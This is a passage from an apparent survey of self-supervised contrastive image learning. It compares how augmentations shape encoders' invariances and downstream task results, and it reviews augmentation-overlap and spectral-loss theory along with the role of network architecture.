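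They compute the score from individual numbers in the embedding, called units. A unit fires when its value passes a threshold, set so that each unit fires on about as many images as one class contains. For each class, they take pictures of its objects that vary in some way, such as viewpoint, find the ten units that fire on the most pictures, and average those units' firing rates. A score of 84% means that the ten units fire on 84% of the pictures on average. Because each unit can fire on only a small share of all images, an encoder cannot get a high score by having its units fire on every image.

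To test invariance to occlusion, the researchers cropped tracked objects from videos in which annotators had marked how much of each object was hidden. They used photographs of 1,000 objects, each on a turntable, for viewpoint and lighting, and pictures from 12 categories for differences between objects of the same kind.

| Change between the pictures | Trained with labels | MoCo-v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
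| Occlusion | 80.9% | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| Viewpoint | 89.5% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| Direction of light | 94.6% | 90.3% | 87.7% |
| Colour of light | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Different object of the same category | 66.1% | 62.5% | 53.0% |

The contrastive encoders did better only on occlusion, probably because crops often cut off part of an object, and matching two crops trains the network to cope with the missing part. The contrastive loss pushes two different chairs apart just as it pushes apart a chair and a dog, which works against invariance to the particular object. No standard augmentation shows an object from behind. Purushwalkam and Gupta write that the contrastive methods "fail to capture" viewpoint invariance, but they measured a shortfall of about four percentage points, which supports a weaker claim.

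In reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the paper's referees expressed doubts about the score. One worried that firing rates capture only part of the difference between two embeddings. Another asked why encoders trained on strong colour changes were not more invariant to the colour of light than the encoder trained with labels. Purushwalkam and Gupta replied that the standard colour augmentations do not include the kind of change that coloured light produces, which satisfied the referee. On that account, training with an augmentation that closely resembles a real change does not guarantee extra invariance to that change.

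Cropping can also teach a model to embed different objects alike. If one crop of a living room shows a couch and another shows a refrigerator, training pulls the embeddings of couches and refrigerators together. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object in the middle, which hides the problem. To expose it, Purushwalkam and Gupta trained MoCo-v2 on 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes and, separately, on 118,000 single objects cut out of such scenes. Training on single objects gave a mean average precision of 75.3 on test images that showed one object each, against 71.9 for training on scenes. Training on scenes did better on uncropped test images, with 64.4 against 59.6. A referee objected that any model does best on images like its training images. The researchers replied that, with a carefully chosen subset of data, training on single objects could score higher on scenes too.

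They then used video as a source of viewpoint changes, since objects in it turn and move by themselves. Their baseline, MoCo-v2 trained on separate video frames, had a viewpoint score of 81.6%. Pairing frames from different times in the same video raised the score to 83.9%, and also pairing regions tracked from one frame to the next raised it to 85.0%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 30.3% for the baseline to 36.5% with tracked regions. It fell to 29.3% when only whole frames were paired, so greater viewpoint invariance was evidently not enough to improve that task. All these encoders kept the standard augmentations, so the experiment tests video only as an addition to cropping and recolouring.

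### One method with three sets of augmentations

Encoders trained with and without labels differ in much more than their augmentations. Ericsson and colleagues removed most of the other differences by training the same network, a ResNet-50, with the same method, MoCo-v2, on the same ImageNet photographs for 200 epochs, and changing only the augmentations:

- Default: random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes, conversion to grey and blur
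- Spatial: random crops and horizontal flips only
- Appearance: colour changes, conversion to grey and blur only

They then altered 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs in 18 ways and compared the embeddings before and after. For rotation, they averaged over 256 angles between 0 and 360 degrees. The table gives some of the cosine similarities, computed after centring and rescaling. The untrained network has random weights.

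| Synthetic change | Untrained | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Shift of up to 16 pixels | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Resized crop | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Hue | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Conversion to grey | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

None of the three encoders was trained on rotated photographs, yet the Spatial encoder became far more invariant to rotation than the others. Learned invariance seems to extend to related alterations. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, rotation also moved the Spatial encoder's embeddings less, by 33 on average. It moved the Appearance encoder's by 62, which is about the distance to an unrelated photograph.

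Training can also make an encoder more sensitive. The untrained network scored 0.60 for hue invariance, and the Spatial encoder scored 0.42. The colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues found would explain this, since a network trained on crops alone does better if it registers colour precisely.

The encoder scored low on invariance to blur and crops, although it was trained on both, partly because the test changes were larger than the training ones. The blur's radius parameter went up to 20 in the test but only 2 in training, and the test crops were smaller on average. The scores also measure the encoder's output, which is less invariant than the projector's. Several invariances were still rising at 200 epochs, so longer training might have raised all the scores.

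The Default encoder usually fell between the two specialised ones. Ericsson and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which gaining spatial invariance means losing some appearance invariance, and vice versa. They also found that ResNet-50s trained by BYOL, DINO, Barlow Twins and the clustering method SwAV all lay between the Spatial and Appearance encoders on both kinds of invariance. These results don't prove that an encoder could never be strongly invariant to both kinds of change. For hue and small shifts, the Default encoder is already close to the better of the two specialised encoders.

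### From synthetic changes to real ones

Shifting an image's pixels doesn't fully reproduce how an object's appearance changes as you walk around it. To test whether the learned invariances carry over to real changes like this, Ericsson and colleagues collected photographs of the same objects, textures and scenes under such changes and compared the embeddings in the same way.

| Real change | Untrained | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
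|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and scale of an object | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Viewpoint on an object | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Direction of light on an object | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Colour temperature of light on a texture | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Exposure | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Camera blur | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Invariances learned from augmentations mostly carry over to real changes in a scene. Crops and flips made the encoder more invariant to pose and viewpoint, and recolouring made it more invariant to exposure and to the colour of light. The exception is the direction of light. The Spatial encoder, trained with crops and flips, was the most invariant to it, although one would expect colour and brightness changes to help most. This is because the photographs show an object in a dark room under one moving spotlight, so changing the light hides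 some parts and reveals others, much as a crop does.

The camera blur row is another example of why scores need a baseline. A trained network had a similarity of 0.90, but a network with random weights scored 0.91.

Speicher and colleagues also found that learned invariance carries over only partly to a different kind of image. They trained networks with labels on small synthetic images, using one kind of alteration for each network. On images like those in training, the average sensitivity score was 0.14 for the alteration a network had learned to ignore and 0.40 for other alterations. On photographs from CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.37 and 0.50, so the gap was half as large.

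### Recovering position and colour from the embedding

Ericsson and colleagues checked their results with the regression test on Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-generated images introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, under a coloured spotlight against a coloured background. The rendering program sets ten other properties: the object's position and rotation, each along three axes, the spotlight's position, and the hues of the object, spotlight and background. Because these values are known exactly, a regression on the embeddings can be scored against them.

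"Causal" refers to the dataset making some properties depend on others. The object's class, the background and the spotlight vary independently, but the object's other properties depend on them. A hare, for instance, tends to match the colour of its surroundings, as real hares do. Most earlier datasets of this kind treated properties as independent, which they seldom are in nature.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained small contrastive encoders on these images, and their results show the colour shortcut unusually clearly. With small crops as the main augmentation, the background hue could be recovered perfectly (R² of 1.00), while a classifier named the object correctly 14% of the time, which is chance for seven classes. With colour distortion alone, the classifier's accuracy rose to 42% and R² for the background hue fell to 0.01. With both augmentations, the classifier's accuracy was 100%.

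The same experiments show that an augmentation only loosely controls what an encoder ignores. After training with small crops and colour distortion, R² for the object's position was still 0.69. When the researchers instead made pairs by moving the object and changing the hues inside the drawing program, R² was 0.22. Rotating the finished image also moves the object within the frame, so rotation changes two properties when the experimenter may have meant to change only one.

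Ericsson and colleagues trained their three encoders on ImageNet, not on Causal3DIdent. They fitted a nonlinear regression to the encoders' embeddings of 20,480 images and tested it on 40,960 others. Their last encoder in the table below joins the embeddings of all three models into one vector.

| Property recovered (R²) | Spatial | Appearance | All three joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object position, three axes | 0.84–0.91 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.94–0.97 |
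| Object rotation, three axes | 0.62–0.67 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Object colour | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Spotlight colour | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Background colour | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Each specialised encoder did worse on the properties it had learned to be invariant to, but most of the information about them was still there. The Appearance encoder had a similarity of 0.99 under changes of hue, yet the regression explained 88% of the variation in background colour. A flexible predictor can therefore recover a property even when the encoder is highly invariant to it by the similarity measure.

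Training with spatial augmentations in particular seems to preserve spatial information. In the networks that *SEIS* compared, training on shifted, rotated and rescaled images increased both invariance and equivariance in the deeper layers, so the embeddings changed less when an image was transformed, and the remaining changes were more predictable.

### Which tasks gain

Ericsson and colleagues then tested the encoders on six downstream tasks with linear probes. Three tasks, scored by accuracy, are to classify everyday objects in CIFAR-10 and Caltech101 and flower species in Flowers. The other three, scored by R², depend on where things are. Two are to find facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, in 300W and CelebA, and the third is to estimate body pose in Leeds Sports Pose.

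| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | Caltech101 | Flowers | 300W | CelebA | Sports Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Default | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Spatial | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The Spatial and Appearance encoders rank in opposite orders on Flowers and 300W. The Spatial encoder identified 74% of the flowers, while the Appearance encoder identified 20%, no better than the untrained network. On 300W, the Appearance encoder reached 0.68 and the Spatial encoder 0.17, which is below the untrained network. These results make sense if petal colour helps to tell flowers apart and if finding the corner of an eye requires knowing where it is in the picture. An encoder that embeds a face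 and its shifted copy alike loses some of that information about position.

The encoders differ less on the other tasks. On CelebA, the Appearance encoder led Default by only 0.02. On Sports Pose, Spatial and Appearance were nearly tied, and both did worse than Default. The general claim that tasks about position favour invariance to appearance therefore depends heavily on 300W.

Default beat Spatial by nine percentage points on Flowers, even though it is far more invariant to hue, with a similarity of 0.93 against 0.42. If colour helps to identify flowers, colour augmentation must have brought some other benefit that outweighed the lost colour information, probably by blocking the colour shortcut.

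All the self-supervised methods in the wider comparison, including BYOL and DINO, did better on classification than either specialised encoder, but their average on the three position tasks was worse than the Appearance encoder's. Ericsson and colleagues conclude that the field has tuned its standard augmentations to object recognition, because that is what the popular benchmarks measure.

### Joining the three embeddings

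If the specialised encoders hold different information, joining their embeddings end to end would keep all of it. Ericsson and colleagues joined the Default, Spatial and Appearance embeddings into one vector of 6,144 numbers and fitted the same linear models. The average score over the six tasks rose from 0.67 with Default alone to 0.71 with all three.

A longer embedding can help simply because it gives the linear model more numbers to work with, and averaging over several networks reduces the effect of chance quirks in any one of them. To control for these effects, the researchers also joined three Default encoders from separate training runs, and separately trained one Default encoder three times as wide.

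| Embedding | CIFAR-10 | Caltech101 | Flowers | 300W | CelebA | Sports Pose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Default | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Three Defaults joined | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| One wide Default | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Default, Spatial and Appearance joined | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

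About half of the joined embedding's average gain also appears when three Default encoders are joined, so that half doesn't come from differing invariances. On CelebA, nearly all of the gain appears with three Default encoders. Only 300W shows a large extra benefit, with the joined embedding scoring 0.65 against 0.52 for the three Default encoders, and the Appearance encoder alone does slightly better still on that task. The joined embedding is close to the best on every task, but it requires training and running three networks.

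### What the comparison says about cause

The experimenters varied the augmentations and held the method, the architecture and the photographs fixed. This changed both the models' invariances and their results on downstream tasks. The experiment is much stronger evidence than a correlation across published models, which differ in many ways at once.

It is less certain that the invariances produced the results, because removing an augmentation also changes how hard the training task is. Without random crops, both views of a photograph have the same layout, so the Appearance encoder could probably match them by comparing the positions of edges. Its failure on Flowers might therefore come from having learned little about objects in general rather than from a missing invariance. The Default encoder's win on Flowers supports this explanation, since blocking a shortcut mattered more there than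 keeping colour information.

The study is also small. It covers only one training method and one architecture in detail, and the most striking contrast comes from just one of its six tasks. The error margins come from dividing each task's data into five parts in different ways, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with a second training run. Its rank correlations between invariances and task scores use only five encoders.

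Speicher and colleagues answered several of these objections, though in networks trained with labels. They pasted 61 cut-out objects onto backgrounds and altered the objects in up to 18 ways. Then they trained pairs of networks to recognise 30 of the objects. One network in each pair was trained on the three alterations that the later task would use, such as rotation, blur and a reduced number of colours, and the other on three different ones. On the later task, with new objects and frozen embeddings, the networks trained on the matching alterations did much better, averaged over ten runs. A difference in training difficulty cannot easily explain this, because both networks in a pair learned their training task about equally well.

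Speicher and colleagues compared this effect with the effects of other choices. In the synthetic images, having the right alterations mattered more than increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 images or choosing among five architectures, including a vision transformer. With CIFAR photographs, the alterations mattered about as much as the architecture, and about as much as or less than the number of training images. The researchers point out that the last comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because a larger set of bird images also shows birds in more poses and colours, which may itself teach invariance. The advantage shrank when they retrained the whole network on the new task with plenty of data.

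Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, came closer to changing invariance alone. They left a trained DINO encoder unchanged and added a small network after it, which they trained to make the output invariant to rotation while barely changing the embeddings of ordinary photographs. A linear classifier for STL-10 then labelled 94% of arbitrarily rotated images correctly, compared with 71% without the added network. The same approach raised accuracy on noisy images from 58% to 86%. Because the encoder was the same in both conditions, the added invariance must account for the gain. The test images were themselves rotated or noisy, so the result shows that invariance helps when a task contains that variation, but leaves open whether it improves an embedding of unaltered images.

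### Newer encoders

Studies of newer models have measured released encoders. These differ in size, training data and loss as well as in augmentations, so the studies can show which invariances current encoders have but are weak evidence of what produced them.

DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO, shows the familiar pattern of strong invariance to shifts and weak invariance to rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) fitted a linear probe that labels each part of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to. It then altered the photographs, computed their features and moved these back to their original places before applying the probe. The overlap between predicted and true regions scored 0.762 for unaltered photographs and 0.760 for shifted ones, but fell to 0.476 after a vertical flip and 0.456 after a quarter turn. Since the features had been moved back into place, the drop means that their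 content had changed.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four encoders on rotated images of written characters: DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP (the latter two learn to match images with captions), and the image encoder of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. In all four, the similarity between the embeddings of the original and rotated images fell as the angle increased, most steeply in DINOv2. These are raw cosine similarities, and all the images show black strokes on white, so different characters may have similar embeddings too.

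Qwen2.5-VL's encoder kept the embeddings of an image and its rotated copy relatively similar at large angles, but this did not help the full vision-language model recognise a rotated character. When Qiu and colleagues showed the 7-billion-parameter model a handwritten character and a rotated copy, and asked whether rotating one could give the other, it answered yes in only 2% of cases. Two stronger 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, answered yes in 55% and 70%. The task requires information about both the character's identity and its change in angle, and a perfectly rotation-invariant embedding would supply only the identity.

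Self-supervised encoders have improved somewhat on viewpoint invariance since Purushwalkam and Gupta found contrastive encoders behind. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well an encoder's features identify the parts of an object from a new angle. DINOv3, released in 2025, did best, followed by DINOv2 and DINO. SigLIP2, an encoder trained with captions, did much worse. None of these models was explicitly trained for viewpoint invariance. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, which presumably show many kinds of objects from many sides, and it has an extra loss term that keeps the features of image regions stable during long training.

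DINOv3 seems to be stable across viewpoints without discarding the viewpoint. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) probed successive layers of several encoders for the information needed to tell whether two pictures show the same object at different rotations. On photorealistic scenes, most encoders held this information in their early and middle layers and lost it towards the final layers, while DINOv3 kept it through the last layer.

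## Why does matching two views of one image bring different images of a class together?

SimCLR treats every photograph as its own class, so nothing in training indicates that two photographs of tulips belong together. Yet a linear probe on the trained encoder can tell tulips from cars, so the tulip embeddings must lie on the same side of some linear boundary.

A leading explanation is that augmentation can make different photographs of one class look alike. Tight crops of two different cars may each show only a tyre, and the two tyres may look almost the same. Training pulls the embedding of each car towards the embedding of its tyre crop, so the two cars' embeddings move closer together even though the cars never form a positive pair. *Chaos Is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this augmentation overlap.

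### Six photographs as a graph

Zhang and colleagues describe overlap with an augmentation graph. Each photograph is a point, and two photographs are linked if they can be altered to give exactly the same view. For example, suppose cars A and B have matching tyres, cars B and C have matching headlights, tulips D and E have matching petals, and tulips E and F have matching leaves.

| Augmentation | Links | Separate groups | Embeddings if alignment is perfect |
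|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: crops keep nearly the whole photograph | None | 6 | Six points, in any arrangement |
| Moderate: crops can show a single part | A–B, B–C, D–E, E–F | 2 | All cars at one point, all tulips at another |
| Excessive: crops can show a patch of plain colour | The same four, and C–D | 1 | All six photographs at one point |

With moderate augmentation, aligning the views of each photograph also brings linked photographs together. Suppose training has brought any two views of the same photograph within a distance ε of each other. Every view of A and every view of B is then within ε of the tyre view they share, so any view of A is within 2ε of any view of B. A and C have no view in common, but B shares the tyre view with A and the headlight view with C. Those two views are within ε of each other, so any view of A is within 3ε of any view of C. Each further link adds another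 ε to this bound.

If augmentation is excessive, a patch of C's red bonnet can look the same as a patch of D's red petal. This one link joins the two groups, so perfect alignment forces cars and tulips to the same point.

### Perfect alignment with chance accuracy

With weak augmentation, an encoder can minimise the training loss and still be useless. Suppose it places the six photographs at equal distances around a circle, with all views of a photograph at a single point. Alignment is perfect, and uniformity is as good as six points allow. Swapping two photographs doesn't change the loss, so all 120 possible orders around the circle give the same loss. Only 36 of them keep the three cars next to each other, so that a straight line can separate them from the tulips.

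Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this counterexample. Their encoder scatters N photographs from K classes at random over a sphere and maps all views of each photograph to one point. This encoder minimizes the contrastive loss, but when N is large, a classifier's accuracy is barely above 1/K (10% for ten classes). Invariance to the augmentations and an even spread are therefore not enough to make an embedding good.

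The proof shows that such encoders exist, but not that training finds them. The networks that Wang and Isola trained on alignment and uniformity alone did well on downstream tasks, so something besides those two objectives must have led them to a good arrangement, and overlap is one candidate.

### From independent views to connected classes

Early guarantees avoided the counterexample by making a strong assumption. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assumed that the two views x and x⁺ in a positive pair are independent given the class label y:

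p(x, x⁺ | y) = p(x | y) p(x⁺ | y)

If two views of an image were independent given its class, the second view of a tulip would be no more like the first than a random view of any other tulip. Matching the second view would then be the same, on average, as matching the centre of the tulip class. Wang and colleagues point out that training without labels would then be as informative as training with them. Real views are far from independent, because if one crop shows red petals, the other probably does too.

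Zhang and colleagues replaced the assumption with weaker ones. They compare the contrastive loss, L_contr, with the loss of a simple classifier, L_class, which compares each embedding with the average embedding of each class. Both losses use a temperature of 1 and averages instead of sums over the alternatives. With M negatives, the paper proves three upper bounds:

- Views independent given the label: L_class ≤ L_contr + e/√M
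- Partners with different labels at most a fraction α of the time: L_class ≤ L_contr + 2√V + 4√α + e/√M
- The same, with each class connected in the augmentation graph: L_class ≤ L_contr + 2Dε + 4√α + e/√M

Here e is about 2.718, V is the variance of the embeddings within a class, and D measures how many links separate the photographs of a class. The second bound does not exclude the counterexample, where each class is scattered over the whole sphere and V is close to 1. The third bound replaces V with the distance that can build up along a chain of links. The two losses become equal if alignment is perfect, augmentation never changes the class, and there are unlimited negatives.

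These bounds explain how classes could form but are too loose to predict accuracy. With ten classes, D = 2, ε = 0.1, α = 0.01 and the 8,190 negatives of a SimCLR batch, the extra terms come to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.83. On this scale, an uninformative embedding has a classification loss of 0, and the best possible arrangement of ten classes has a loss of −0.93. Even if the contrastive loss also reached −0.93, the third bound would only guarantee a classification loss below −0.10, which is hardly better than guessing.

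### The spectral contrastive loss

In this graph, a link counts the same whether A and B share a view often or once in a billion crops. But a rare shared view exerts little pull during training, while the loss keeps pushing A and B apart as negatives. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, had already dealt with this by giving the links weights. The points in their graph are the views themselves, and the link between views x and x′ has the weight

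w(x, x′) = E[p(x | x̄) p(x′ | x̄)]

where the average is over photographs x̄. This is the probability that x and x′ turn up as a positive pair.

Spectral clustering is an older method for finding groups in a graph. It arranges the weights in a matrix, rescales them, computes the matrix's leading eigenvectors and uses each point's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates. For a graph of all possible views, the matrix would be far too large to store. HaoChen and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible network can learn equivalent coordinates, as far as a linear probe is concerned, by minimising the spectral contrastive loss:

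L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

The first term pulls partners together, and the second pushes the outputs for unrelated views towards right angles.

The largest possible eigenvalue is 1, and it occurs once for each separate group of images. For the six photographs, it occurs twice with moderate augmentation, and the two eigenvectors separate cars from tulips. With weak augmentation it occurs six times, and a two-dimensional embedding can use any two of those directions, which may be unrelated to the classes. With excessive augmentation it occurs only once, but if C and D rarely produce the same view, the second eigenvalue is just below 1 and its eigenvector still separates cars from tulips. A few misleading links therefore don't stop the spectral loss from separating the classes, though they would if alignment had to be perfect.

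HaoChen and colleagues use this to bound the error of a linear probe. If a view nearly always reveals the class of its photograph, the labels rarely change across a link. Any labelling that rarely changes across links lies almost entirely within the leading eigenvectors, so a linear probe can recover it from them. For an embedding of k numbers, where k is at least twice the number of classes, the error is at most about

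α/ρ²

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here α is the error rate of the best classifier that guesses the class from a single view. ρ is roughly the share of link weight that some piece must lose when one divides the graph into k/2 pieces. The error is small if classes rarely share views and if the views within each class are hard to split into further groups. The paper argues that α should usually be much smaller than ρ².

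The spectral loss that the theory analyzes also works in practice. After 100 passes through ImageNet, a linear probe on its embedding reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for SimCLR and 68.1% for SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, after 800 passes, it reached 92.1%, compared with 90.6% for SimCLR and 91.4% for SimSiam.

### How strong the augmentations must be

Zhang and colleagues used random graph theory to study how links appear as augmentation gets stronger. In their model, the photographs of each class are scattered at random around a centre, and augmentation adds random noise of strength r. If r is below the smallest distance between two photographs, there are no links. As r grows, links appear until every pair within a class is linked. Once r exceeds half the smallest distance between class centres, different classes start to share views.

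A class is connected if a chain of links joins any photograph to any other, even if most pairs have no direct link. The paper estimates the smallest augmentation strength that achieves this. The number of photographs appears in the estimate under a dth root, where d is the number of dimensions, so adding photographs barely lowers the required strength when d is large. For CIFAR-10, where each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, a thousand times as many photographs would lower it by less than 1% by this formula.

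Random noise strong enough to cover the distance between different images of a class would make the pictures unrecognisable. Cropping and colour changes can alter the pixels just as much while leaving the object recognisable, which would explain why contrastive methods depend on them.

The researchers then trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with crops of three sizes and estimated which test photographs shared views.

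| Share of the photograph in each crop | Links that join the same class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Most photographs had no links | 25% |
| 8–100% | 96.4% | 75% |
| 1–3% | 12.4% | 29% |

With ten classes of equal size, about 10% of random links would join photographs of the same class, so the links in the last row are close to random.

Overlap theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers counted a link when a pretrained model gave two views similar features, even if the views didn't match. A model that already groups photographs by class will find links within classes. The low accuracy with the largest crops also has another possible cause, since a model can easily match two nearly identical views without learning anything about objects. Zhang and colleagues also use overlap to derive a score for ranking encoders without labels.

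### Gathering a class or separating it from others

Stronger augmentation creates more overlap but also makes positive pairs harder to align. Liu, Tang and Liu (2024), in *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning*, therefore doubt that contrastive learning works mainly by bringing members of each class together. They studied graphs, such as networks of researchers linked by the papers they wrote together. Each item in the graph has its own embedding, and augmentation randomly deletes connections and features.

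Accuracy rose at first as Liu and colleagues deleted more. The average distance from an item to the centre of its own class did not fall, but its distance to the centres of other classes rose sharply. They conclude that the gain came from separating classes, and that perfect alignment can make an embedding worse. Accuracy dropped when they deleted too much.

The results contradict overlap theory less than the title suggests. If a class stays the same size while the others move away, it becomes more compact relative to the gaps between classes, which is what a classifier needs. The experiment changed augmentation strength and alignment quality together, so it can't show that worse alignment would help if the augmentations stayed the same. The mathematical argument relies partly on the fact that a lower bound on the classification loss falls as alignment gets worse but, as the researchers acknowledge,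 a smaller lower bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

For images, pushing negatives apart can't be the whole explanation, because BYOL and DINO have no negatives and their embeddings also separate classes.

### Whether real photographs share views

All versions of overlap theory assume that augmentation preserves the class. This seems safe for photographs of single objects, but it is less safe for cluttered scenes, where two crops may show different objects.

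The assumption that photographs share views is much more doubtful. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each class. For each class, they trained a network to identify which of the 5,000 photographs an augmented view came from. Guessing would be right 0.02% of the time, but the networks were right more than 99.5% of the time on new views, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations.

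At most about one view in 200 could therefore have been truly ambiguous. This doesn't prove that the classes are disconnected, because a single shared view is enough to create a link in Zhang and colleagues' graph. But links this rare would do very little to bring embeddings together. They would also weaken the spectral guarantee, since Saunshi and colleagues proved that ρ must be small when views are easy to trace to their source. Both α and ρ² are then tiny, and the guarantee, which depends on α/ρ², is informative only if α is much smaller than ρ².

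HaoChen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that a graph built from an actual dataset would have almost no edges, and they base their theory on the graph of all photographs that could exist. Photographs of two very different French bulldogs may share no view, but a long series of other possible bulldog photographs could connect them, each sharing views with the next. A test on 5,000 photographs can't rule this out, though it counts against the claim that the photographs in a training set are themselves connected.

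Most of the photographs in such a series are not in the encoder's training data. The encoder can benefit from them only if it gives similar embeddings to similar inputs, including ones it was not trained on. For real photographs, then, the plausible premise is that views of the same class look similar, and the network has to map them to similar embeddings. HaoChen and colleagues' result for finite datasets therefore assumes a network that can represent the right eigenvectors and is not too complex.

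### What the architecture contributes

Saunshi and colleagues argue that a theory of contrastive learning is incomplete if it considers only the augmentations and the loss. They prove that when photographs share no views, one can reassign any encoder's outputs among the photographs so that the loss is no higher but accuracy is close to chance. This extends the argument about six photographs on a circle. A guarantee that ignores the type of network must also hold for the reshuffled encoder, so it cannot guarantee accuracy much above chance.

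A small artificial example shows how the type of network can determine whether matching views brings different inputs of a class together. Each input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. Augmentation multiplies all the other numbers by a random factor between 0 and 1. This never changes a sign, so no two inputs share a view.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
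|---|---|---|
| Good solution, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Bad solution, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Multilayer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Multilayer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder had the worst loss of the five but nearly the best accuracy. It cannot compute the sign of a number, so it can become invariant to the shrinking only by ignoring the numbers that shrink. A multilayer network can compute signs, so it can be invariant and still use these irrelevant numbers to tell inputs apart.

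Saunshi and colleagues found a similar result with photographs. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 photograph and its views, so that no two photographs could share a view. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, two architectures with few built-in assumptions about images, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet ignored the added pixels and still classified well. Contrastive learning can therefore succeed without any exact overlap between the views of different photographs if the network is suitable.

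With SimCLR's ordinary augmentations, the three architectures gave similar results, but the differences grew when the researchers removed cropping. Strong augmentation seems to make the choice of architecture matter less. But even with the full set of augmentations, the researchers could deliberately train a slightly modified ResNet to reach a low contrastive loss but poor accuracy.

An experiment with news articles is harder to reconcile with overlap theory. When each view was either the first or the second half of an article, a transformer and a recurrent network learned embeddings that predicted the topic poorly. Both did well once the full article was also allowed as a view. Adding the full article should make views of different articles less likely to coincide, so overlap theory gives no reason to expect an improvement. A model that averages word embeddings, and so ignores word order,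 reached about 90% accuracy both with and without the full article as a view.

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, responded by adding the network's architecture to the spectral theory. In the revised theory, a group of views matters only if the network can produce an output that distinguishes it from the others. The graph may contain very many disconnected groups, but a limited network can distinguish only some of them, and its embedding needs dimensions only for those.

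They show this with a similar example that uses lists of +1s and −1s. If each list has 20 numbers and augmentation leaves the first three alone, a linear encoder needs an embedding of only three numbers to classify the lists perfectly by any one of those three. An encoder with no restrictions can minimise the same loss and still be useless for the task, even with an embedding of 524,288 numbers. Tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also suggested that the network can single out only a small number of groups.

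*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking when an encoder recovers the factors that generated an image, such as position and colour, with the distances between them intact. The paper proves that minimising the loss achieves this in an idealised case where the two views can differ in every factor. If the views always share some factor, an encoder that distorts the distances can have a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. Augmentations meant to preserve the class keep some factors shared by design. With a corrected loss, an encoder that preserves the distances is among the best solutions, but others can match it, so which one is learned depends on the architecture. The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the prediction that architecture matters more when the augmentations vary less.

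## Which variation must the augmentations cover?

SimCLR's colour shortcut showed that training a network to match two views does not teach it to ignore variation that the views share. A common explanation of self-supervised learning is therefore that the augmentations must cover the nuisance variation, meaning they must change it between views. This explanation concerns which properties of a photograph the trained network keeps, whereas the augmentation graph describes which photographs can share a view.

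### A flower with two measurements

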